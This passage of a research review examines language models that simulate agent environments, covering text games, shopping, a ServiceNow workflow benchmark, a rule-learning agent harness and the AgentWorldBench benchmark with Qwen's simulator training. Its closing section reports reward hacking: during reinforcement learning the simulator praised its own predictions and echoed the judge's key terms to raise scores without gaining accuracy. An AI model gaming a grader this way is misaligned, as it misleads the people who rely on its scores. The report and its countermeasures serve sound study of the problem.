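The effect of more training data fits this reading. Accuracy on the three games levelled off at about 20,000 runs, while WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 and StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 calls. A household game has a limited number of rules, whereas more shopping trips can keep revealing new products. Model size had a similar effect, in that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as larger ones on the games, but larger models were clearly better on WebShop and StableToolBench.

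Training one simulator on several environments at once, with 1,000 runs from each, also improved its predictions, especially for TextWorld and WebShop. The exception was StableToolBench, where a separately trained model did better.

### New rooms and other agents

Li and colleagues tested whether simulators had merely memorised their training games by using ALFWorld games with new layouts of familiar room types and with room types absent from training. The Qwen simulator's average ratio was 0.94 for new layouts and 0.96 for new room types, almost the same as before. It had therefore learned something general about opening, taking and moving things. But the prompt still listed the contents of each new room, so the simulator did not have to predict where anything was.

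All the training runs came from GPT-4o, and the simulator was often less reliable for weaker agents, which try things that GPT-4o would not. With GPT-4o-mini, the Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.70 on SciWorld and 0.16 on WebShop. Li and colleagues' claim that the ratio reliably exceeds 90% for stronger agents such as GPT-5 and Claude is roughly true on ALFWorld and TextWorld, but not on SciWorld or WebShop. On SciWorld, both agents were below 0.9 with either simulator, and on WebShop, GPT-5's ratio was only about 0.6.

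More varied training data might help. For SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, one of four agents absent from the mixed data, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with the mixed data. The average for those four absent agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at SciWorld, so its higher ratio comes from a rise in replayed success from 6.15% to 10.26%, an increase of about eight tasks out of 200. The average also gives each agent's ratio equal weight, even though some agents succeed four times as often as GPT-4o-mini. In their main results, Li and colleagues instead divide average replayed success by average real success. The figure for the four unfamiliar agents rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 when computed that way.

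### A trial run before buying

In WebShop, clicking "buy now" ends the task, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. Li and colleagues had the agent simulate the purchase first. The agent bought the item only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. They varied the maximum number of these checks per task and measured the success rate.

| Agent | No check | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
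|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.99 | 7.50 | 7.59 | 7.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.73 | 33.33 | 29.37 | 25.60 |
| GPT-4o | 29.36 | 32.41 | 34.86 | 36.70 |
| GPT-5 | 51.00 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 51.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.00 | 62.00 | 64.00 | 62.00 |

Every agent did better with checks than without, but only GPT-4-turbo gained more than eight points. Many of the other gains amount to a handful of tasks. For most agents, allowing 50 checks was no better than allowing a few. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lengthen the history and change how the agent behaves, making its runs less like those they trained the simulator on.

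The useful part of this prediction is the success flag, not the page that appears after the purchase. The simulator had learned from thousands of GPT-4o's shopping trips which purchases the shop accepts as fitting the request, so it may have helped mainly by predicting whether the shop would accept the agent's choice. The paper doesn't compare this agent with one that simply rereads the request before buying, so it's unclear how much the simulation itself contributes.

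The simulator was also useful for training agents. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter agent on 1,000 successful runs from the real environment and another on 1,000 from the simulator. The two did equally well on SciWorld, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. In another experiment, they trained the agent to predict the environment's replies before training it to act. The conference version reports a 15% gain on SciWorld from this preparation.

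### Drift from turn to turn

A success rate for whole runs doesn't show when the simulation began to go wrong. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compared early turns with late ones. The study trained two kinds of simulator on more than 239,000 recorded runs from nine environments, including customer service and software engineering.

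An ordinary language model writes its reply from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. Deshpande expected this to help because the parts of a reply depend on one another. In a delivery record, for instance, the fee may depend on a depot listed further down. A diffusion model can fill in the depot first, but an ordinary model has to write the fee before the depot.

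The diffusion simulators failed 3.2% of the checks on the state in the first five turns and 8.3% after turn 25. For the ordinary simulators, the failure rate rose from 3.9% to 10.6%. The formula's assumption of a constant error rate is therefore wrong for both, and the length of the run affects the error rate more than the order of writing does. These figures don't separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer history. Deshpande would need to repeat the late turns with a corrected history to separate them, as Sinha and colleagues did in the adding task.

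### Worlds that change by themselves

In most of these environments, little happens unless the agent acts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, tested models on six worlds that keep changing, such as a leaking space station or a town on the eve of an outbreak. A program computes exactly how each world develops. The model predicts which fields of the world's record will change and their new values, and is scored with the F1 measure used earlier for web pages.

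In one mode, nobody intervenes. The model receives the initial state and predicts the changes over successive periods of 48 time units, without ever learning what really happened. In the other mode, the model controls one character. It predicts everything that will change up to its next decision, then gets to see the real result. Chen and colleagues also varied how much they told the model about the rules. They averaged over seven models to compare scores at the beginning and end of the runs:

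| Mode | Information about the rules | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | detailed rules | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| No feedback | general description | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Feedback after each action | brief descriptions of the actions | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The scores fell much less when the models were given the real results. This suggests that most of the decline without feedback came from the models' own accumulated errors rather than from later periods being harder to predict. The comparison isn't exact, since the two modes also differ in what the model predicts and over how long.

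The scores in the second row mostly reflect missing information. The general description left out some of the numbers in the rules, and a model that is never shown a result cannot work them out. Models still partly predicted which rules would take effect, with F1 scores of 0.28 to 0.50, but their scores for the resulting values were only 0.03 to 0.15.

In the mode with feedback, the models also had to predict the state 48 time units ahead under a plan of their own. They scored about 0.15 on average, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.225. Chen and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably predict that far ahead. But in the mode without feedback, where each period is also 48 units long, models with detailed rules scored 0.68 in the first period, so distance alone can't explain the low score. The effects of the plan, or less complete information about the world's own processes,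 may account for much of it.

The averages also combine very different scores. With detailed rules and no feedback, Kimi K3 scored 0.72 and GLM 5.3 scored 0.24 over whole runs. Chen and colleagues treat Kimi K3's results as preliminary because they come from a single set of runs.

### Keeping the record straight

A second part of the benchmark tests record-keeping rather than prediction. The model receives a story in instalments and must use tool calls to add each event to the world's record, including steps the story leaves out. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. If the model records that the gate is open but omits the courier handing the card to the guard, the recorded history is wrong even though the final state is right.

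Chen and colleagues therefore report two scores. For completion, a language model judges required events and objects, as well as prohibitions. For relation, programs use the judge's findings to check whether events happened in the right order and had the right causes. Over nine stories, each at three levels of difficulty, Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest, with 0.813 for completion and 0.738 for relation. The other models scored 0.69 to 0.75 for completion and 0.51 to 0.63 for relation. Both scores tended to fall as the story went on, at every level of difficulty.

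At the hardest level, every model did worst on causal links, and the models satisfied only 35.6% of them on average. The same arithmetic as before explains part of this, because a link counts only if the effect and all its causes are in the record. A model that records each event independently with probability 0.8 will have all three events of a two-cause link only 51% of the time, even if it never gets the order wrong.

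Errors in this task don't have to persist, because a program stores the world's state and the model can look it up at any time. In one run, Qwen-3.8 Flash scored zero on the first instalment and at least 0.90 on every later one. But in seven of its 93 runs, it began acceptably and its completion score later fell below 0.2. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had no such runs, although the two models' average completion scores were almost the same.

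## Hidden workflows in a business database (World of Workflows)

In a company's database, one change can trigger others in tables that the agent never opens, whereas a click in a simulated shop mostly changes the page in front of the agent. The hidden changes come from rules that employees have written to run in the background. World of Workflows (Gupta et al., January 2026) tests whether language models can predict these changes. It runs on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to manage IT support, equipment and internal requests. The agent works in a practice copy with invented data, using 108 tools that create, read, update and delete records.

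The copy contains two kinds of automation, business rules and workflows. A business rule runs as soon as a record changes, for instance to set one field based on the others. A workflow can run through many steps and tables, and one workflow can trigger another. The models are not given the definitions of either kind.

The 234 tasks fall into four groups:

- 67 audit predictions, in which the model reads a sequence of actions and lists every field that will change
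- 67 action predictions, in which the model reads the changes from those same sequences and names the actions
- 50 tasks in constraint understanding, in which the model reads the record of a finished run and finds which company policy it broke, and at which action
- 50 agentic tasks, in which the model itself carries out a job of about 13 steps and has to respect the policies

Experts wrote ten policies for the last two groups. For example, a user may not have more than three active incidents (reported faults), and nobody may publish a flagged article.

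### Two success messages and a missing laptop

Another policy forbids assigning an asset, such as a computer, to a user whose clearance is below the level the asset requires. Two hidden workflows make this policy easy to break. The first lowers a user's clearance by one level whenever a new assignment leaves the user with more than three assets. Whenever a user's clearance changes, the second takes away every asset that requires a higher clearance than the new level.

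Suppose user X has clearance 3 and three assets, including a laptop that requires clearance 3. An agent has to give X two more assets, D and E, which also require clearance 3. (The workflows come from the paper, but the laptop and the clearance levels are invented.)

| Event | What the agent sees | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns D | success | X has four assets |
| The first workflow runs | nothing | X has clearance 2 |
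| The second workflow runs | nothing | X has lost the laptop and D |
| The agent assigns E | success | X has E without the clearance for it |

X has three assets and isn't cleared for one of them, but the agent would conclude from the two replies that X has five. Both assignments were allowed in the state the agent knew about, and the second broke the policy only because of what the first had triggered.

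### Listing every changed field

In audit prediction, the model receives one to five actions and predicts the changes each one causes, without seeing any real outcome between actions. Gupta and colleagues ran the same actions in ServiceNow to get the reference outcomes. They left out system tables, where one action can change hundreds of entries that have little to do with the business. The table gives the scores in percent.

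| Model and measure | 1 action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, intersection over union | 22 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, intersection over union | 32 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, intersection over union | 31 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 13 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1, exact match | 0 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, exact match | 0 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
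| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exact match | 0 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes. For example, when an agent creates an incident, ServiceNow also adds entries to a table of metrics, and the models tended to miss such side effects. Gemini 3 Pro listed about the right number of changes, so many of its entries must have been wrong. All three models scored above 50% on actions that manage users and did badly on knowledge-base articles and catalogue items. Some errors were only notational, such as writing "0" where the database stores "False".

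### Why longer sequences don't simply score worse

Exact match starts at 0% and peaks at four actions, whereas both measures would fall steadily as the sequences got longer if errors only accumulated. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the model gets no initial state at the first step. A change counts only if its old value is right too, and a model can only guess the priority of an incident it hasn't been shown. But if the first action creates the incident, the model has the old priority when the second action raises it.

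This explanation doesn't fit the other measure. Intersection over union also requires the old value, yet it is highest for single actions.

The mix of actions probably also matters. With four actions, Sonnet 4.5's exact match was 18.8% and its intersection over union was 20%. If both are averages over the same steps, the exact matches account for nearly all of the intersection over union, and the other predictions barely overlapped with the real changes. The exact matches may have been on lookups, which change nothing, or on actions with very few effects.

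The sample is also small, with 67 sequences divided among five lengths, or about 13 per length. A model that generally got 8% of steps right would get all 13 single actions wrong about a third of the time, so the 0% is weaker evidence than it looks.

### From the changes back to the action

In action prediction, the model gets the full list of changes and has to work out what caused them, so it does not need to foresee side effects. GPT-5.1 named the correct tool in 77.8% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 79.0% and Sonnet 4.5 in 81.7%. But they got the tool and all its parameters right in only 27.3%, 18.3% and 28.1% of cases, respectively.

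Many of the errors involved identifiers. ServiceNow gives every record an internal code, the sys_id, and the reference answers use that code. In 73.5% of the wrong user identifiers, the model had given the username instead, and in 91.2% of the wrong incident identifiers it had given the incident's number. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that models treat a user as text and not as an entry in a database. However, according to the specification printed in the paper, the tool for updating an incident accepts an "Incident ID or sys_id", so some answers that the test marked wrong may have been calls that would have worked.

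### Agents with and without the change log

For the other two groups of tasks, Gupta and colleagues tested the model both with the tools' replies alone and with the audit log added. The log lists every change to the database after each action, including changes made by hidden workflows.

When models only had to find the broken policy in a finished run, the log raised accuracy from 4–6% to 24–42%. The low scores without the log are unsurprising, since the replies usually don't contain the change that broke the policy. Models with the log found the violation in 70–80% of runs that had only one. They did much worse on runs with several violations, whose logs were about twice as long, at 109,000 tokens on average.

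The agentic tasks show how much the log helps an agent that has to act. The table gives the percentage of the 50 tasks each agent completed, and the percentage it completed without ever breaking a policy.

| Agent | Replies only: completed | Replies only: no violation | With log: completed | With log: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
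| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

The relative gains are large, but they start from very few clean successes. GPT-5.1 went from one to seven, and Sonnet 4.5 from two to fifteen. The 50 tasks are variations on ten templates, so an agent that learns to avoid one workflow can gain several successes. The log raised the cost of each task to between 1.6 and 2.9 times what it was without the log, because the models had much more to read.

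Even with the log, Sonnet 4.5 broke a policy in about half of the tasks it completed. Agents lost track of records that several workflows had changed, and treated a task as finished when a workflow had already undone it. They generally did not try to reverse violations. Some tasks are impossible without breaking a policy, and no model identified these, although the prompt included an instruction to report such cases.

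### Blindness or missing information

Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to "dynamics blindness", meaning that models fill in plausible-sounding changes instead of simulating the system. The audit predictions are weak evidence for this. The prompt contained table schemas, tool descriptions and worked examples, but no workflow rules. It also referred to an initial state, although according to the paper the model had none at the first step. Without the workflow rules, a model could not work out by simulation that a fourth asset lowers a user's clearance by one level. Other changes, such as the metrics entries, may be standard ServiceNow behaviour that a model could know from its training. The paper doesn't score the two kinds of change separately, so we can't tell how much of the failure was avoidable.

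The agentic tasks are better evidence because the agents could have checked the database. Before assigning E, an agent could have read X's record again and seen the lower clearance. It could have avoided this violation without knowing the workflow if it had suspected that something might have changed. Yet agents finished in 11 to 13 steps on average, fewer than the reference solutions took, so they could have made few such checks.

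The failures that remain when the agent can see the log are also evidence against the models, though some are weaker evidence than others. In the asset example, the log shows the lower clearance in time for the agent to hold back E. For other policies, the log shows the change too late. One policy forbids moving a user to another group if the user would lose clearance and have to give up assets, but the log shows the loss only after the move. Since the task fails if a policy is violated at any point, an agent would have to know that rule beforehand.

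To separate the two causes, a test has to give the rules to some models and withhold them from others. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) did this with CascadeBench, a set of prediction tasks on a live platform with invented database tables that no model could remember from training. The table gives intersection over union, in percent. In the middle condition, the model starts without the rules but can search the system's configuration for them before predicting.

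| Model | Rules in the prompt | Model looks up the rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 32.1 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 10.3 |

Missing rules therefore account for about 30 points of these models' error, and other causes account for almost 60 more. Even with the rules in the prompt, the models scored about 60% when they only had to name the right field, not its new value. Some outcomes depend on the order in which the platform runs conflicting rules, and the configuration doesn't fully show that order, but much of the remaining error must come from applying the rules wrongly. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models made many wrong predictions even when given a tool's code.

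On World of Workflows itself, looking up the rules helped less, probably because the models already knew more about ServiceNow's usual tables than about invented ones. For single actions, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 40% to 45% and Sonnet 4.6's from 32% to 44%. These scores can't be compared directly with the original ones. Without the rules, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 22% when Gupta and colleagues tested it but scored 35.6% in the newer paper, so details of the set-up must matter a good deal.

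### Whether unseen rules make a fair test

Whether the test is fair depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A company that wants to know whether it can deploy an agent in its system without preparation should test the agent with the rules hidden. Gupta and colleagues defend the set-up on these grounds, because detailed logs are slow and expensive and often require special access. However, the set-up is an unfair test of reasoning, because a model loses points for lacking information it was never given.

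Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, object that the rules are usually not secret, because the platform stores them as records that an agent with the right permissions can read. They also warn against having a model memorize one set of rules. After training on recorded transitions, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 91.6% on new cases similar to its training data but only 41.3% on CascadeBench, with the rules in the prompt both times.

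The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The original paper also calls it a fallacy to expect good predictions from an unprepared model in such a system, and recommends that agents run small experiments to learn how it behaves. The practical question is what to do when an agent can't read the system's rules. The newer paper acknowledges that lookup has no advantage over a plain prompt in that case.

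### A ledger of learned rules

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, tried the experimental approach on World of Workflows. Their system, E-Ledger, is a harness, meaning the software around a model that controls what the model reads, remembers and is allowed to do. The ledger contains a list of hidden rules the system has learned and an up-to-date record of the users, assets and other items in the current task.

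At each step, one agent proposes an action and predicts what it will change. A second agent collects the facts that the company's policies depend on, such as the number of incidents a user already has. An ordinary program, compiled from the written policies, then allows the action, blocks it or requests more information, and the model cannot override its decision. After the action, a third agent uses the tool's reply and the learned rules to update the ledger.

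In the asset example, a ledger that contained the two workflows would record X's lower clearance after the first assignment, even though the reply reports only success. The program would then block the assignment of E. Without the workflows, the ledger would still list X at clearance 3, and the program would allow the violation.

The list of rules starts out empty, and a procedure called WorldAbduct fills it. After each training task, a model reviews the run from four angles:

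- whether the predicted changes and the ledger agree with the replies
- whether later events point to a change that no reply showed
- why the policy program refused an action
- whether the agent was right to stop when it did

Each review can produce a correction to the agents' instructions or a guess about a hidden rule. Another agent then tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment, with up to 50 actions and three revisions. A rule enters the ledger only if the experiment supports it.

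### The server that cost too much

In one training task, an agent had to register six pieces of hardware at stated prices. It created all of them and got a success message each time, but a server entered at $10,500 had a stored cost of $12,575. The evaluator stopped at the first error it found, so it reported only this one. Because it reported no errors for the five cheaper items, the reviewing model guessed that the system marks up only assets worth more than $10,000.

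The testing agent registered new servers at $9,000 and $10,000 and read the records back. The stored costs were $10,850 and $12,000, so there was no threshold. Together with the first result, they gave the rule

$$\text{stored cost} = 1.15 \times \text{entered cost} + 500$$

Further trials with other models and prices between $5,000 and $20,000 were consistent with it. The change happened about a second after the asset was created, so it was delayed as well as unreported. The agent also found that a later correction to the price stays in place, so future agents can work around the problem by creating the asset, reading the cost and setting it again.

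Three readings were enough to work out this formula. A model could not have guessed it from general knowledge, and looking it up might not have worked either, since the agent searched the system's scripts for such a rule and found none.

### What the ledger gained

Gao and colleagues divided the 50 agentic tasks into 20 for training, 10 for choosing between versions of the harness and 20 for the final test. They compared WorldAbduct with MemoHarness, a method that draws lessons from past runs but doesn't test them by experiment. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed without a violation.

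| Model | No harness | E-Ledger before learning | E-Ledger with MemoHarness | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 25 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35 | 30 | 65 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 50 | 75 | 80 |

The harness helped three of the four models only slightly before it had learned any rules. When Gao and colleagues removed the learned rules from the finished GLM-5.3-Flash system, its score fell from 75% to 40%. The model and the rest of the harness stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that missing information causes much of the failure on World of Workflows.

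Gao and colleagues checked the 54 rules in the four final ledgers by hand against the real workflows. They found that 49 were fully correct and five had conditions that were too narrow or too broad. GLM-5.3-Flash scored lower, at 65%, when the system wrote its guesses into the ledger without testing them.

The comparison between methods is less certain. The lead over MemoHarness is one to three of the 20 test tasks, and each configuration ran only once. The test tasks are also variants of the ten types used in training, so the hidden rules the system had learned were the ones it needed. The results show that an agent can learn the rules of one system by working in it, but they don't show how many tasks it would need in a company with thousands of rules. During training, all the methods could inspect stored records through the tools, and an agent with narrower access would find fewer rules.

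The scores also include credit for correctly refusing three categories of task that are impossible under the policies. If these are three of the ten task types, an agent that refused every task would score 30%, about what the models scored without a harness. WorldAbduct scored well above that, at 65% to 80%.

### When a rule disappears

The rules in World of Workflows never change, and Gao and colleagues froze their ledger before the final test. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a smaller ServiceNow environment, with nine tables and 25 hidden rules, to find out what happens when the rules change. Successive versions of the environment modify one rule, then add one, then remove one, and the agent is not told about the changes.

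The agent changes records, watches what follows and writes down the rules it infers. It then uses these notes to predict the effects of new actions. Averaged over three models, its predictions scored 81.8% on intersection over union, compared with 74.0% for an agent that looked up the rules again for every question. With the notes, the agent predicted fewer changes that never happened. In three repeated runs with one of the models, the average advantage was 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 points in that model's main results.

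Mishra and colleagues let these agents read the rule definitions while taking notes, so the agents didn't rely on experiments alone. They recovered between 14 and 17 of the 20 rules that the note format could express.

All three models corrected the modified rule and added the new one, but none deleted the rule that no longer existed. It had recalculated an order line's total whenever the quantity or unit cost changed. An agent notices a new effect when it appears, but to discover that an old one has stopped, it has to repeat the action or see that the rule is missing from the system's active rules. These agents were allowed to read those rules. Until an agent discovers the change, it will keep predicting a new total that the database never records.

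## Terminals, code repositories and screens (AgentWorldBench)

The ServiceNow tests compared predictions with changes in a database, most of which the agent never sees. AgentWorldBench scores only what the agent does see. The Qwen Team released it in June 2026 with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, along with two models that it had trained specifically to simulate environments. The benchmark covers seven domains:

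- Terminal: commands and keystrokes in a Linux shell
- SWE (software engineering): a coding agent's tools for reading, editing and running files
- MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software): calls to services such as the note-taking program Notion
- Search: web searches and the text of web pages
- Android, Web and OS: taps, clicks and typing on phones, in browsers and on desktop computers

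Screens appear as text outlines of their elements, so the model never has to read or produce an image.

### From agent sessions to test items

The Qwen Team ran five agents on tasks from nine benchmarks and recorded each action with the environment's real reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the sessions in the four text domains, and three Qwen models helped produce the screen sessions. Each test item is a session stopped at one action. The model under test gets a description of the environment, the session so far, and the action, and has to write the environment's reply.

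The team took the first step, the last step and three in between from each text session. The model has no history at the first step and the most to keep track of at the last. For screens, the team chose harder steps, because the result of typing into a text field is too easy to predict. It then kept a random half of the items, leaving 2,170. SWE and Search each make up about a fifth of these, and the three screen domains make up about a tenth each.

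The history always contains the real replies, even if the model would have predicted them wrongly, so a mistake can't carry over from one item to the next. This was also true of the 2024 test on text games, but that test supplied the complete state. Here the model usually has to reconstruct the state from the session.

### What a terminal's output depends on

A terminal shows little of the state that determines its output. To predict a directory listing, a model has to track the current directory and which files the session has created, renamed or deleted there. A Python script may fail because a package it needs isn't installed. Some prompts describe the initial state, such as the operating system, the installed packages and the free disk space. When a prompt doesn't, the model has to infer these from earlier output or guess.

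In one example from the paper, the agent runs `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. The command requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes it to a Python tool that formats JSON. But the machine lacks Node.js, which the server needs, so the server never started and nothing is listening on port 3000. The request fails, and the `-s` option suppresses the error message, so the formatting tool receives empty input and prints an error about invalid JSON. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models predicted this error. A model that had lost track of the missing software would probably have predicted neatly formatted data.

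In another session, the terminal printed a short file, and several steps later the agent asked for the file's size. The model counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53 bytes.

### Five ratings for each prediction

The judge, GPT-5.2, gives each prediction five ratings from 1 to 5:

- format: whether the layout is right, for example the shell prompt or the structure of a JSON reply
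- factuality: whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct
- consistency: whether the reply fits the earlier steps and doesn't contradict itself
- realism: whether it behaves like the real environment, with plausible values and typical error messages
- quality: whether it is complete without being too long

The Qwen Team chose GPT-5.2 from three candidates because it was the best at telling real replies from simulated ones in blind comparisons.

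The judge's three standards for how closely content must match can all apply to a single reply. Suppose an agent creates a file called notes.txt and then lists the directory with file times. The prediction must include notes.txt, because the session determines that part of the reply. If the directory also contains older files that the session hasn't shown, the model may invent plausible ones instead. The times only need to be in a valid format and a reasonable range. This is fair because the model can't know the older files, but it means a prediction can get the top rating while listing files that don't exist.

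The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model tracks an unreported change unless a later command in the sample reveals it. In the earlier example of a command that deletes report.txt and prints nothing, an empty reply earns full marks even if the model would still treat the file as present at the next step. The mistake affects the score only if a later item depends on the file, and by Long and colleagues' count, the 354 terminal items come from just 76 sessions. The ServiceNow tests would have caught the mistake immediately because they compare the database itself.

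### Scores by domain

The table shows the average ratings of some of the 16 models, rescaled to 0 to 100.

| Model | MCP | Search | Terminal | SWE | Android | Web | OS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | about 60 | 50.98 | 67.89 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 60.00 | 51.80 | 68.58 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 61.74 | 51.42 | 70.20 | 57.80 |
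| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 61.50 | 54.66 | 66.62 | 56.59 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 64.79 | 36.69 | 53.96 | 65.63 | 58.17 | 49.55 | 65.92 | 56.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.27 | 27.61 | 51.26 | 59.44 | 55.17 | 50.32 | 63.70 | 52.97 |

The scores are mean ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. If a rating of 1 counts as 0 and a rating of 5 as 100, the top score of 58.71 corresponds to an average rating of 3.35, and GPT-5.4's score corresponds to 3.33.

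The Qwen Team's large model has the highest overall score but leads in only two domains, Search and SWE. Its overall lead of 0.46 points is too small to show that it is the better simulator. The Qwen Team gives no margin of error. However, Long and colleagues compared pairs of simulators on four of the seven domains and found that the differences had standard errors of about 0.8 to 1.6 points per domain. If the other domains and models are similar, the standard error of the overall difference is about half a point, as large as the lead. The ranking also depends on the choice of domains. Without Search, Claude Opus 4.6 would come first, with 62.6 to the large Qwen model's 62.2.

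Models score lowest by far on search. To simulate a search engine, a model has to know what is on the web, which it can't work out by reasoning about the query. Simulating the shop in From Word to World posed the same problem, because the model had to know the shop's products.

All three candidate judges gave their lowest ratings for factuality and their highest for format and consistency. In Long and colleagues' results for web pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 for format but only 37.6 for factuality, which corresponds to an average rating of about 2.5. Under the judge's guidelines for web pages, a 2 means the main result of the action is wrong, and a 3 means it is right but several important details are wrong. The overall score of 54.23 therefore combines almost perfect formatting with serious errors in content.

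Newer models have overtaken the large Qwen model in three domains. In October 2026, Long and colleagues tested two of them with an ordinary prompt and the official judge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65 on Terminal, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.80 on Android and 54.23 on Web. On SWE, the large Qwen model (68.49) still scored higher than both GPT-5.6 Sol (65.87) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (63.50).

### Notes from recorded sessions

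Long and colleagues also showed that a model can improve without further training. Their system, Trace2Env, turns recorded sessions into a reference on the environment that includes the available commands, their usual effects and examples of real output. During the simulation, the model consults this reference and keeps a record of the current state. With a reference built from 20 terminal sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal score rose from 55.76 to 65.42.

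Part of this gain came from layout, since the format score rose from 66.2 to 80.7, but factuality also improved, from 41.7 to 50.5. The model had evidently been losing points for not matching how this particular terminal presents its output, as well as for wrongly predicting what commands do.

Removing the record of the current state lowered the score by only about one point, a difference not much larger than its standard error of 0.8. AgentWorldBench may be the wrong test for such a record, because it supplies the real history at every step. On the household game ALFWorld, Long and colleagues also replayed whole simulated runs in the real game, as Li and colleagues had done. With an ordinary prompt, the agent succeeded in 97% of simulated tasks but only 3% of replays. With Trace2Env, it succeeded in 88% of simulated tasks and 85% of replays.

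In one failed replay, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the game doesn't accept. The simulator reported success and stayed consistent with that mistake until the task ended. With Trace2Env, the simulator correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent later found the right command, "move". A single-step test would count the false report of success as one bad prediction, although it made the whole run fail.

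### Three stages of training

The Qwen Team trained its models in three stages, using a total of more than ten million recorded interactions. In continued pretraining, the models learned to reproduce environments' replies token by token, without reasoning first. The training data also included texts on subjects such as medicine, law and industrial control, because simulating a hospital system, for instance, requires medical knowledge. Many real replies merely repeat the request. The team kept these replies in the history but trained the models on only 5% of the tokens in the most repetitive ones.

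Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three answers to each of 10,250 questions, and a judge picked the best. The team discarded questions whose best answer was too poor, which left 7,094 examples.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on one step from each of about 92,000 sessions. Nine tenths of the reward came from a judge that gave the same five ratings used in the benchmark, and one tenth came from programs that checked whether an answer was right.

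The large model scored 58.71 overall, compared with 54.74 for the ordinary Qwen3.5 model of the same size, and the small model scored 56.39, compared with 47.73. The large model gained about seven points each on Search and OS, but nothing on MCP. During reinforcement learning, most of the improvement in the small model's format rating came in the first 90 steps, while consistency took about 250. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 on the five-point scale and was still the lowest rating at the end.

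In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team used only terminal sessions for reinforcement learning. The score rose by 14.2 points on Terminal, and also by 11.8 on Search, 11.5 on SWE and 5.0 on MCP. The team takes this as evidence that the model learned something general about how environments respond, but much of the improvement may have come from learning what a good answer looks like. Terminal sessions contain few facts about what a search engine would return, and the gains appeared within the first ten steps. The starting model also scored only 32.8 on Terminal, compared with 46.13 for the ordinary Qwen3.5 model of that size.

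The same concern applies to the main results. The Qwen Team took its training and test data from separate sources, so its models were not trained on the test items. However, they were trained for the benchmark's marking scheme, unlike the competing models. Qwen has published the small model's weights, so others can test it under different rules. That model came 15th of 20 on the benchmark by Saban and colleagues.

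### Learning to please the judge

The model began praising its own predictions during reinforcement learning. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its ratings without making the predictions more accurate.

To counter flattery, the Qwen Team showed the judge only the prediction, without the model's reasoning, and had it give no credit for praise where the content must match exactly. The team also included the results of the programs' checks in the reward, since praise can't affect them. These measures make flattery less useful, but the judge still supplied 90% of the reward, so other ways of inflating the judge's scores may have remained.

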